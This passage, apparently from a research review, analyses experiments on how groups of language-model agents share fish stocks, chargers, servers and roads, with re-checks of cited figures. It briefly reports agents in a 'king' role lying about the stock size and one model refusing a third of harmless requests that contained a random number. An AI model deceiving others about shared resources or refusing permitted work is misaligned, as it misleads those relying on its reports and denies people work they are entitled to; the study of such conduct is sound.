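In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each law and showed voters its effects before a majority could enact it. Five agents each needed 7 units of fish a round, and an agent that could not cover this from its catch or savings dropped out permanently. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, and counted a run as successful if it lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved.

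In a lake that could supply 50 units a round, laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 percent, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a lake that shrank until it could supply only 28 units, the success rate was 0 without laws and 2.5 percent with them. Demand was 0.7 times the yield in the first lake and 1.25 times the yield in the second, so if self-government helped, it was where there was enough for everyone.

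Rehm's shrinking lake was a harder problem than the energy reserve because energy users could switch off some demand and carry on, whereas the fishers could survive only on savings or with fewer members. The fishers often proposed laws to exile someone, but only 1.6 percent of these laws passed when the preview named the victim. Rehm then replayed votes on one such law. It passed 8 percent of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 55 percent when the removal was deferred until a future crisis. The agents' willingness to exile a member depended heavily on how the ballot presented the decision.

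Extended reasoning and a common treasury that started with 100 units each raised the success rate in the shrinking lake from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. With extended reasoning, all 11 successful runs involved removing members, whereas 10 of the 11 successful runs with the treasury kept all five members. The treasury is the more useful precedent for an energy community, where removing a member would mean cutting off a household. A reserve set aside in advance can get a group through a shortage that its members are unlikely to resolve by vote.

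### One agent that takes more

A single member can undermine a group's restraint. Piatti and colleagues took groups of four GPT-4o agents and added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. In *Social Priors* (2026), a group of four agents that could sustain the resource by itself never lasted 12 months once the researchers added a fifth agent trained to be antisocial.

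An agent may also take more because its position allows it to. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one of four agents the last move in each round. This agent was either a "boss", which faced the same limit as the others, or a "king", which could take everything left. In another version, the king also announced the size of the stock to the others and could lie about it. All four agents in a run used the same model. The table gives the percentage of runs, out of five, that lasted all 12 rounds.

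| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 preserved the stock in every run among equals and in none with a king, so good behaviour in one role did not carry over to another. GPT-4o-mini's groups with a king collapsed in the first round, even though the model had correctly answered every test question about how much an agent could sustainably take. An operator that tests agents only among equals could miss the risk of collapse in a system where one company sees everyone else's draws before making its own.

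### Larger groups and imitation

All these groups had at most ten members. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups by having a model write a strategy once, as a program, instead of making every decision. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that served either the user or the group.

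They then simulated 512 users who could see roughly how satisfied others were and tended to copy the choices of those who did better. In a game with a shared stock, populations playing in groups of 4 ended up 91 percent of the way from the worst possible welfare to the best, while those playing in groups of 64 ended up 15 percent of the way. In the small groups, 56 percent of users asked for a group-minded strategy, compared with 19 percent in the large ones.

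Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to chance variation between groups. Some groups of four consist entirely of group-minded users, who do so well that others copy them. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish users, who earn more than the group-minded members beside them, so others copy the selfish users.

Even when all 64 strategies came from Gemini and were meant to serve the group, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare. With Claude and GPT, group-minded strategies did well at every group size as long as they made up most of the group. If households on a street start with cooperative settings, they could therefore manage a reserve well at first, then drain it as they copy neighbours who seem to be getting more out of their agents.

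### Whether stronger models still deplete the resource

Stronger models did better in the original GovSim, and by 2026 GPT-5 and o3 could preserve a stock in every run when all agents were equal. Borah's agents did this without talking to each other, but they knew exactly how the stock regrew and how many rounds remained, and they saw a history of earlier rounds. The agents sharing the energy reserve had none of this information.

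Agents also gave up little by holding back in Borah's game. An agent earned a third of a point for each dollar it took, but every agent earned a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool, so taking a dollar gained an agent only a twelfth of a point in that round. In GovSim and in the energy reserve, agents get no benefit from what they leave behind until somebody uses it later. This difference may be why even GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, preserved the stock among equals in Borah's game.

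Longer reasoning also had mixed results. It helped Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Rehm's agents, but not GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3 in the energy reserve. None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, so it is unknown whether they would drain the reserve under the same conditions. Repeating the energy experiment with such models, once with the original prompt and once with the full regrowth rule and a record of past rounds, would help show whether agents drain the reserve because they are short-sighted or because they lack information.

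## Agents competing for a fixed number of slots

Unlike the energy reserve, a bank of chargers cannot run down, so its users only need to avoid all turning up at once.

### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated this problem with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. In the usual version, people enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 percent of them go, and would otherwise rather have stayed at home. They all decide at the same time. Any forecast that everybody believes turns out to be wrong, because they all go if they expect an empty bar and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

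N agents each decide whether to claim one of C slots, and claiming benefits an agent only if no more than C agents do it. For example, if seven cars share two chargers and each independently tries to charge with probability 2/7, two cars try on average, but more than two try in 32 percent of rounds. In another 36 percent, at least one charger is idle. Lowering the probability to 1/7 cuts overload to 6.5 percent of rounds, but no car tries in 34 percent of them.

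A rota that gives each car two evenings in seven always uses both chargers and never overloads them. But somebody has to draw it up, or the agents have to arrive at it themselves. The learning agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to arrive at such a rota.

### Five levels of sophistication

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied how overload changes as agents become more sophisticated. Seven agents competed for between one and six slots. They ran on language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters, because models this small could run inside a device without a reliable internet connection.

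These models only continue text. Each round, an agent's model receives the recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next number. A program outside the agent adds up the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to C to get f, the forecast chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a leaning, p, between 0 and 1, and claims a place with probability pf + (1 − p)(1 − f). If f is 0.3, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and claims a place with probability 0.3, while one with p = 0 does the opposite and claims a place with probability 0.7.

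An agent gains a point for claiming a slot when there is room or holding back when there is an overload, and loses a point otherwise. Learning adjusts only the agent's leaning, in small steps, and does not change the language model.

| Level | How agents decide | Learning | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin flip with probability C/N | No | No |
| 2 | Identical models | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different models | No | No |
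| 4 | Different models | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different models | Yes | Yes |

At level 5, additional code sorts the agents into groups, which Johnson calls tribes. An agent's loyalty to its group rises or falls with the group's performance. When its loyalty falls too low, the code moves it to the group whose leaning is closest to its own. Within about 50 rounds, the agents typically split into a group of three that followed the forecast, a group of three that opposed it and one agent on its own.

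Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the others, running 500 rounds for each of 20 random seeds at each capacity. With one to three places, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload was close to zero once C/N passed 0.6. The curves for all five levels cross near C/N = 0.5. Johnson concludes that learning and model diversity do harm when places are scarce and help when they are plentiful.

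### Why the crossover is at one half

Much of this pattern follows from the formula that turns forecasts into decisions. An agent with a leaning of 1 claims with probability f and an agent with a leaning of 0 claims with probability 1 − f, so together they average one claim per round, whatever the forecast. Johnson's seven starting leanings were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they form three pairs that balance in this way and one agent that claims with probability 1/2. If their forecasts agree, the seven agents average 3.5 claims per round, whether there is one place or six. The later split into three followers, three opposers and one agent in the middle preserves this balance, and Johnson reports that demand stayed at around 3 to 4 even when there was room for more.

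Agents that each claim a slot half the time will usually overload a resource that has slots for fewer than half of them, and fit within one that has slots for more than half. The table shows the share of rounds with an overload for seven cars that use no language model.

| Chargers | Each car claims with probability C/N | Each car flips a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
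| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four chargers, which fall on either side of C/N = 0.5. With one charger, the fair coin's 94 percent is close to the 91.5 percent that Johnson measured at level 5. So such a crossover doesn't require learning, diversity or groups. It appears whenever one population adjusts its demand to capacity and the other keeps its demand near one half.

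Groups lowered overload by about 12 percentage points when there were two places. In a larger test with 15 agents, they lowered it by 11.9 points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson argues that groups limit herding when places are scarce. A bloc of agents that always act together adds the square of its size to the variance of demand, so blocs of three, three and one add 19, compared with 49 for a single bloc of seven. When places are plentiful, Johnson attributes the extra overload to groups making demand vary more than it needs to. Wider swings in demand would be enough to explain both results. If demand averages 3.5, wider swings take it below two more often, which reduces overload when there are two places, and above five more often, which increases overload when there are five.

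When places were scarce, whether diversity looked harmful also depended on the comparison. Level 4, with different models that learn, overloaded less than level 2, with identical models that learn, so diversity helped among learning agents. It looked harmful only in comparison with level 1, whose coin flips don't depend on any model's forecast.

### Winning without getting a place

When seven agents competed for one place, the system at level 5 overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet the agents that followed the forecast won 84.2 percent of the time. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting while the system fails.

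But an agent can use the only place without an overload in at most 8.5 percent of rounds, so these agents must have earned most of their wins by holding back. Because demand was usually well above one, their models forecast little chance of room. The agents that followed the forecast stayed away and scored a point, while those that opposed it kept claiming the place and lost. In at least three quarters of all rounds, a follower won without using the place, so if the place were a charger, an agent could score well and still rarely charge its owner's battery.

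The scoring rule suits a bar, where someone who stays home on a crowded night has made the right choice. Avoiding a queue for a charger is much less useful to a car owner who needs to drive in the morning. That owner would want to know how often the car charged, but the win rate doesn't show this because it counts charging and avoiding a queue as equal successes.

### Identical cheap firmware

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run "identical cheap firmware" on all the cars. If there are five stations, Johnson recommends investing in diverse models and learning.

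The simple firmware in this comparison is level 1, which gives every agent a built-in starting probability of C/N. Setting that probability requires knowing the number of places, C, and the number of agents, N. The other agents know neither. The outside program applies C to their forecasts, but they aren't told what share of rounds they should claim. Level 1's advantage under scarcity could therefore come from this information rather than from its simplicity.

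The built-in probability is also right only if it is based on accurate counts of cars and working chargers. If one of the two chargers breaks and the seven cars go on trying with probability 2/7, overload occurs in 64 percent of rounds, up from 32 percent. To keep working, the firmware would need somebody to supply up-to-date counts.

Identical firmware is safe only if each car makes its own random draw. Suppose all seven cars run the same program and draw the same random number, so that they all try to charge in two rounds out of seven and all hold back in the rest. Overload then occurs in 29 percent of rounds, slightly less often than with independent draws. But in each of those rounds all seven cars compete for two chargers, and in the other 71 percent both chargers are idle. Measuring how often overload occurs would not reveal the difference between shared and independent draws.

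The recommendation for five stations is also weak. Without models or learning, cars that each flip a fair coin to decide whether to charge overload five chargers in only 6 percent of rounds, because they leave an average of about one and a half chargers unused. A city that cared only about overload could get this result from cheap firmware that makes each car try to charge with a lower probability.

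### Do more capable models do worse?

All of Johnson's simulated agents used the same set of small models, so the experiment compares ways of arranging agents and does not show the effect of more capable models. For that, Johnson relies on *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026). That paper reports 43 experiments in which three or four commercial language models repeatedly chose whether to claim one or two places.

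With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent decided by an independent fair coin flip (probability C/N, here 2/4), they would overload it in 31.25 percent.

Unlike Johnson's agents, these knew how many agents and places there were. But their instructions were to win as many rounds as possible under the same scoring rule, not to keep demand within capacity. Suppose the other three agents each claim with probability q. Claiming wins if at most one of them claims, and holding back wins only if all three claim. These outcomes are equally likely when q is about 0.65. If all four agents claim at that rate, none can gain by changing its rate alone, and the system overloads in 57 percent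 of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8 percent is roughly what competent, self-interested agents would produce. The larger models overloaded the system more often than that, so self-interest alone does not explain their result.

Mori and Johnson note in an appendix that, with three agents and one place, the probability that produces the most winners is one half. This overloads the system in 50 percent of rounds, compared with 25.9 percent at a probability of C/N.

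Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs with large and small models also differed in the personalities they assigned to agents and in how they added randomness. In groups of three large models competing for one place, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, contrarians in 70 percent, trend-followers in 81 percent and optimists in 89 percent. A different mix of personalities could therefore easily produce the 19-point gap between large and small models.

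Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson sorted agents into three behavioural types and placed in one type 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models. Agents of this type claimed a slot during an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average. But if the system overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds, and an overload requires claims from at least three of the four agents, the average agent must claim during an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds.

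### Tests with newer models

The closest later test, *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), used the minority game, a version of El Farol in which an odd number of agents each pick one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. Eleven agents ran on either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the same prompt and no personalities. Winners gained a point and losers lost one.

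Groups of only the stronger model, Pro, lost 0.40 points per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for groups of only the weaker model, Flash-Lite. Agents flipping fair coins would lose 0.25, so Flash-Lite did about as well as chance. In mixed groups, a single Pro agent did 0.11 points better than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six they did 0.33 points worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

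Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A stronger agent detects which side the others favor and picks the opposite one. This works only while few agents do it, because when enough of them choose the less popular side, it becomes the more popular one. The tipping point depends on how predictable each group is. If the weaker agents choose the popular side with probability ½ + ε and the stronger ones avoid it with probability r, the advantage ends when the stronger agents' share of the population reaches 2ε/(2ε + 2r − 1). With the values estimated from the experiment, ε = 0.039 and r = 0.737, that share is 14 percent, compared with 13 percent from interpolating between the tested groups.

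The close match is weak evidence, because with so little data the prediction could have been anywhere from 7 to 25 percent. Each setting had at most three runs, with 50 analysed rounds per run. It is also unclear whether the Pro agents were predicting what the others would do, since any shared habit that puts six of the eleven agents on the same side makes them the majority, and the majority loses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that capable agents do worse in general. It supports the narrower claim that copies of one model do badly when they respond to the same history in the same predictable way. The Flash-Lite agents were also copies of one model, but they avoided this problem because their choices were nearly random.

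In other experiments, results did not worsen steadily as capability increased. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves. In two-player games that reward choosing different actions, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well, while several smaller models came close to the worst possible result. Among the smaller models, size did not predict performance. In groups of four or more, most of the smaller models did worse on congestion than the equilibrium benchmark. They did not test the two stronger models in groups of that size because of the cost.

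### Diversity and seeing what others do

Mixing models seems to help when agents need to choose differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), two players each answered an open question, such as naming a city, and earned a reward only if their answers differed. Copies of the same language model still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for pairs of people. Pairing different models or giving the models different personas lowered the rate. A car park whose cars use several manufacturers' agents may therefore have fewer clashes between agents than one where every car uses the same agent, although Johnson's advice for scarce chargers suggests the opposite.

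*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) gives some independent support to Johnson's finding that sensing other agents is unhelpful when places are plentiful. Ilami and Heydari ran an El Farol game with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B and room for 70 percent of them. By default, agents saw only a summary of the last round. The group tended to do worse when agents could see more of each other's past choices. These agents responded to real observations, and no added program sorted them into groups. But the experiment tested only one capacity and one fairly old model, so it does not show whether the effect reverses under scarcity.

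### Letting agents draw lots

Mori and Johnson recommend that agents randomise with probability C/N when overload is dangerous. A language model may not be able to do this by itself. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. None matched those probabilities reliably, even when they could see their earlier choices, but they came close when they could call a random number generator.

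Agents can also use a random number supplied to them. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of four agents had to get as close as possible to one third of their members taking part, without communicating. When each agent received its own random number between 0 and 1, three recent models took part if the number was below one third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers. When all four agents in a group received the same random identifier instead, about nine in ten groups running on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash chose unanimously. If the agents had chosen independently, about one group in five would have been unanimous.

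Private random numbers worked less well for Chong and colleagues. Their agents often mentioned the number but seldom acted on it, and the stronger model did not regain its advantage. One difference is that Ezaki and colleagues stated the target share, which gave agents an obvious threshold for their numbers. Chong and colleagues stated no target and told agents they could ignore the number.

To follow the C/N rule, an agent needs the current number of agents and places, as well as its own random number. An operator that can supply these to seven cars could instead assign each car its charging evenings on a rota, which would avoid the overloads that still occur in 32 percent of rounds when the cars draw independently.

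## Agents that read the same information about available capacity

A rota for two chargers works only while both are in service. When one breaks down or comes back into service, someone has to notice and the other users have to find out, and then they may all turn up at once. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) examines how language-model agents handle such a change, using two simulated servers instead of chargers.

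### Sixteen jobs and two servers

Sixteen agents each have one job to run. In each of four rounds, an agent with an unfinished job sends it to server A or server B, or waits. A can process six jobs per round and B can process two. A server that receives more jobs than it can process picks at random which to accept, and the agents it turns away can try again in the next round. Jobs unfinished after the fourth round miss their deadline. Each agent's instructions are to get its own job done, and the agents cannot communicate.

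The researchers first kept both servers working throughout and used agents running on GPT-6 Luna. Some groups could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In each of these 12 groups, all 16 agents went to A in the first round, and A rejected ten. Those ten could see that B had been idle, so they all went to B, which accepted two. The remaining eight then all went back to A.

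When agents could not see the request counts, most of those that A had turned away tried A again, and jobs waited an average of 0.83 rounds, compared with 1.25 when agents could see the counts. The lowest possible average was 0.5, with eight jobs finished in each of the first two rounds. Every job met its deadline in both cases.

### Discovering that a server is back

In the main experiment, server A was down for two rounds and recovered in the third. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it listed A as unavailable in the two rounds when A was working again. The servers still had enough capacity for every job, but the agents could finish them all only if they discovered that A was back, acted on the evidence and divided their requests between the two servers. Ezaki and colleagues tested these three steps separately.

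To test whether agents would check if server A had recovered, the researchers sent every agent to server B for two rounds, then let the 12 agents with unfinished jobs choose freely. Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that had only the basic rules, or a reminder that reports might be out of date, never tried A in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A might recover once and would then stay up. With a compact status report, only about 1 percent of agents then tried A. With a longer report that gave each server its own timestamp, 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of Haiku agents did.

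The other agents had little to lose by trying A. With 12 agents competing for B's two places, each had a one-in-six chance of success. An agent that thought A was more than one-sixth likely to have recovered could have expected better odds by going there alone. The group risked nothing as long as two agents stayed at B. The agents seem to have treated an old report as current.

In complete games, where the agents chose freely from the start, the same 69 words cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61 to 7 percent when agents had the compact report and could see request counts. The reminder cut them only to 52 percent. The counts helped in these games because they showed a successful request to A before the status report did. Without the 69 words, Haiku agents with the longer report missed 20 percent of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74 percent when they could not. Hiding shared information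 would therefore be a poor general way to reduce herding.

### Acting on another agent's success

For the second task, the researchers sent one agent to A and 11 to B in the third round. Three jobs finished, leaving nine agents for the last round. Some groups then saw a record of the success at A.

Among agents that knew A could recover, the record raised the share choosing A from 18 to 86 percent with Luna and from 25 to 100 percent with Haiku. Missed deadlines fell from 34 to 14 percent with Luna and from 30 to 19 percent with Haiku. Haiku agents that had only the reminder, and so had never tried A, all chose it once they saw the record. One agent that tries A successfully can therefore be enough to lead a whole group to choose it. The record made almost no difference when the status report was only one round old, because the report already showed that A had recovered.

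The benefit was less consistent in later tests. When many agents were already willing to try A without the record, sharing it hardly changed how many jobs Luna and Haiku groups finished. But for GPT-6.1 Sol, sharing the record raised the number of jobs finished in the last round from 2.1 to 6.

### Nine agents and eight places

In that last round, nine agents remained and the two servers could process eight jobs. In all 24 Haiku groups that saw the record and knew A could recover, all nine agents chose A. In each group, six jobs finished, three missed their deadline and B was idle.

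Each of the nine had a 67 percent chance of success. If one had gone to B instead, it would have been certain to succeed, and the others' chances would have risen to 75 percent. This is a coordination failure rather than a social dilemma, because the choice that was best for the group was also best for the agent making it. Having all nine at A is not a Nash equilibrium, but having seven at A and two at B is. Each agent at A then has a 6/7 chance of success, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B, and the two agents at B are certain of a place.

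It is hard to decide which two agents go to B when nothing distinguishes them. If they all apply the same fixed rule to the same information, they will all make the same choice. Computer scientists call the solution symmetry breaking. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which agents on a ring try to pick a different colour from their neighbours, leaves simple deterministic rules out of its comparison because they provably fail at this task. Reasoning alike helps when agents have to agree that A is working, but it works against them when they have to split up, as Sinishaw and colleagues found in their two-player games.

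Identical agents can still split between A and B if each chooses at random. If each of the nine picks A with probability 7/9, seven go there on average and the group finishes about 7.4 jobs. It finishes all eight when two or three agents choose B, which happens about half the time. Selfish agents that knew the capacities and how many agents remained would pick A with probability 0.81 and finish 7.3 jobs. Self-interest would therefore reduce the group's output by about 0.1 jobs, compared with a reduction of 1.4 when everyone goes to A.

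Language models already choose with some randomness, but their probabilities often favor one option too heavily to help. The report's layout also affected these probabilities. Luna agents that saw the record in the compact report chose A 74 percent of the time, and the group finished 7.3 jobs. With the longer report, which had helped them discover the recovery, they chose A 98 percent of the time and the group finished 6.2 jobs.

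Telling agents that nine of them remained did not reliably help either. All the Haiku agents still chose A. The share of Luna agents choosing A fell from 100 to 80 percent with the longer report but rose from 71 to 92 percent with the compact one.

Crowding at A matters only if it leaves jobs unfinished. A could take all the jobs when only six remained, and it could finish all nine in two rounds when the agents had one more round. But with A's capacity cut to three, sharing the record lowered the number of jobs Luna groups finished from 4.7 to 3.8 out of a possible five.

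### Giving each agent a different number

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's private data, without explaining what it was for. Sol groups finished 7.4 jobs, up from 6.0. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups, which had been sending two thirds of their requests to the smaller server, also finished 7.4, up from 4.9. Nearly all Luna and Haiku agents still chose A. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number, and its groups finished slightly fewer jobs than before.

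The next test checked whether the numbers had to differ within a group. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number, while in others each agent received a different one. Each of the 24 numbers appeared equally often in both conditions, so only the grouping changed. The table gives the average number of jobs finished in the last round.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
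|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol agents made 160 of 216 requests to A when groups shared a number and 158 when the numbers differed. Testing these agents one at a time would therefore have shown no difference between the two conditions. But when Sol agents shared a number, every agent went to A in 17 of the 24 groups. In the other seven, most agents went to B, and each group finished only two to four jobs.

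In a related test, Sol agents never chose B when their number was below 0.77, but often did when it was higher. That cutoff is close to 0.75, A's share of the total capacity, so the agents may have been trying to split between A and B in proportion to capacity. The researchers have not tested whether the cutoff moves when the capacities change.

Haiku agents could use the numbers once they had a rule. When the instructions told agents with numbers below 0.22 to go to B and all others to go to A, Haiku and Sol followed them exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. A rule that assigned only the low numbers and left the other agents free to choose was less dependable. It lowered Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25 jobs in one test, because more than half of the free agents also went to B. In a later test, where agents also knew that nine of them remained, it raised the result from 7.1 to 7.7.

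The numbers given to agents must also differ in the digits that the agents use. Ezaki and colleagues studied groups that aimed for one third of their members to take part. They found that some models treat an identifier as a fraction of its largest possible value and take part if that fraction is below the target. One common type of identifier begins with the time of its creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. With such identifiers, about 95 percent of Sol agents and 93 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash agents took part, although every identifier was unique.

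In that study, telling agents to choose independently and at random only partly solved the problem of shared identifiers. Even then, 61 percent of Sol groups and 69 percent of Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 18 percent for Sol and 40 percent for Gemini expected from independent choices.

### A warning that everyone reads

Reminding agents that others have the same information can make herding worse, even though it might be expected to spread them out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). Fifty GPT-5.4-mini agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes, plus up to 80 more in proportion to the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

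| Daily message to all agents | Typical travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads every day, so the crowd moved from one road to the other. With the warning, about 96 percent stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes but would have needed 26 if it alone had switched. None of the ten groups that received the warning broke out of this pattern within 100 rounds.

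Travel was fastest when only some of the agents received the warning. In groups of 20, it took 71 minutes when everyone saw yesterday's times, 95 when everyone received the tip and warning, and 65 when five agents received the warning and the rest saw the times. Giving agents different messages can break the symmetry between them, much as giving them different numbers can.

The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini also did better when it reasoned before answering, with travel times of 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But agents using GPT-6 Luna with reasoning crowded onto one road even when they received only the tip.

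Language-model commuters who crowd onto one road sometimes learn to spread out. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), all 40 simulated commuters took the same road on the first day. Some then switched while others stayed out of habit, and after six days of adjustment both roads took 65 minutes.

Twelve groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes on the two identical roads, whether they saw travel times or the tip and warning. Some people habitually followed the tip and others avoided it, so they spread out without help. In mixed groups with 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. With five agents and 15 people, both averaged 61 minutes.

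Delegation could therefore put owners at a disadvantage when many of their agents run on the same model. An owner might do better by switching the agent off and choosing the less crowded road, but only while most other owners leave theirs on.

The format of shared information can also determine whether agents move together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), the same three researchers placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. Each agent read a description of where the others were, then moved forward, moved back or stayed put. The agents were not told to line up. When each move had a larger effect, GPT-5.4-mini agents lined up in all six runs if they read summary statistics and in none if they read histograms. Claude agents did the opposite. A status display that keeps one company's agents apart may therefore synchronize another company's agents.

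### Old reports in computer networks

Engineers had already found the same kind of herding in ordinary load-balancing software. In *How Useful is Old Information?* (2000), Mitzenmacher compared it to a supermarket announcing a new checkout, which often makes that checkout's queue the longest. He simulated 100 servers that published their queue lengths at regular intervals. Between updates, every new job went to the few servers that had looked least busy, and the others emptied. Under heavy load, even a short delay between updates made this method worse than choosing a server at random.

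Mitzenmacher's simplest remedy was to send each job to the shorter of two randomly chosen servers' queues. Because the pairs differ, jobs spread across the servers even though they all rely on the same old report. Giving each job a report of a different random age also reduced herding considerably. Random start delays likewise keep identical car chargers from all starting at once.

The best method depends on how old the information is. Dahlin's *Interpreting Stale Load Information* describes one of Mitzenmacher's settings, in which choosing the shortest reported queue was clearly best if updates came more than ten times in the length of an average job. As updates became rarer, comparing two servers soon worked better, and choosing at random worked best once updates were more than 36 job lengths apart. Dahlin proposed using the age of the report and the rate of new jobs to calculate each server's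 share of jobs, then having each job choose a server at random in those proportions. This beat the other methods by up to 60 percent when reports were moderately old, but it can do badly if the estimated rate of new jobs is wrong.

Mitzenmacher also tested what happens when some jobs ignore the two-server rule and go straight to the shortest reported queue. In simulations where the queue reports were always exactly five job lengths old, when 1 percent of jobs did this, those jobs took 4.67 job lengths on average and the others took 4.96. When 25 percent did it, they took 7.16 and the others took 5.71. Beyond a certain share, the jobs that broke the rule slowed themselves down more than they slowed the others.

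Herding remains a problem in modern systems. *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021) cites Netflix as a company that tries to avoid it by limiting the queue information it uses. According to *PSP* (2026), a paper on data-centre networks, information only microseconds old can cause herding when traffic is fast enough.

### Assigning jobs centrally

A central coordinator could send seven of the nine jobs to A and two to B, so that eight finish every time. That is 0.6 more than the average when each agent independently chooses A with probability 7/9. Independent choice already finishes 1.4 more jobs on average than everyone choosing A, so most of the benefit in this example is available without a coordinator.

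One of Mitzenmacher's methods comes close to central assignment. Each arriving job adds itself to a shared record of queue lengths, so the next job can take it into account before the servers send an update. When updates were rare, this method worked considerably better than comparing two random servers. It requires every job to use the same up-to-date record, which is easier to arrange inside one company's data centre than among agents from many owners.

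Ezaki and colleagues suggest an AI coordinator that sees all unfinished jobs, assigns them one at a time and updates the remaining capacity after each. They propose comparing it with a simple scheduling program that has the same information, but have not yet done so. For nine jobs and two servers with known capacities, the simple program would be enough. An AI coordinator might be more useful for judging whether a server has recovered when the status report is out of date. Even then, the simple program could send B two jobs and test A with the rest, which B could not have processed anyway.

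Agents would have little reason to disobey a seven-to-two assignment, because none could improve its own chances by switching servers. They might still object to how the coordinator assigned the places, since the two agents at B are certain to finish while one of the seven at A will miss its deadline. A coordinator that always gave the places at B to the same owners' agents would be efficient but unfair.

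## Devices that respond to the same signal at the same moment

Equipment already on the grid can act in unison, much as language models do when they all read the same status report. Solar inverters, car chargers and data-centre power supplies follow fixed rules that an engineer, a regulator or an owner chose. They are not AI agents, and they neither learn nor predict what other devices will do. But a rule that works well for one device can cause trouble when thousands apply it at once in response to the same frequency, price or voltage.

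### What people already delegate

An electric car is the largest flexible load in most homes that have one. According to Hirth's *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026), a home charger can draw 11 kilowatts, more than the peak demand of a typical single-family house. Owners can usually schedule charging through an app, and many apps pick the cheap hours automatically. Home batteries and heat pumps can follow similar timers and price rules.

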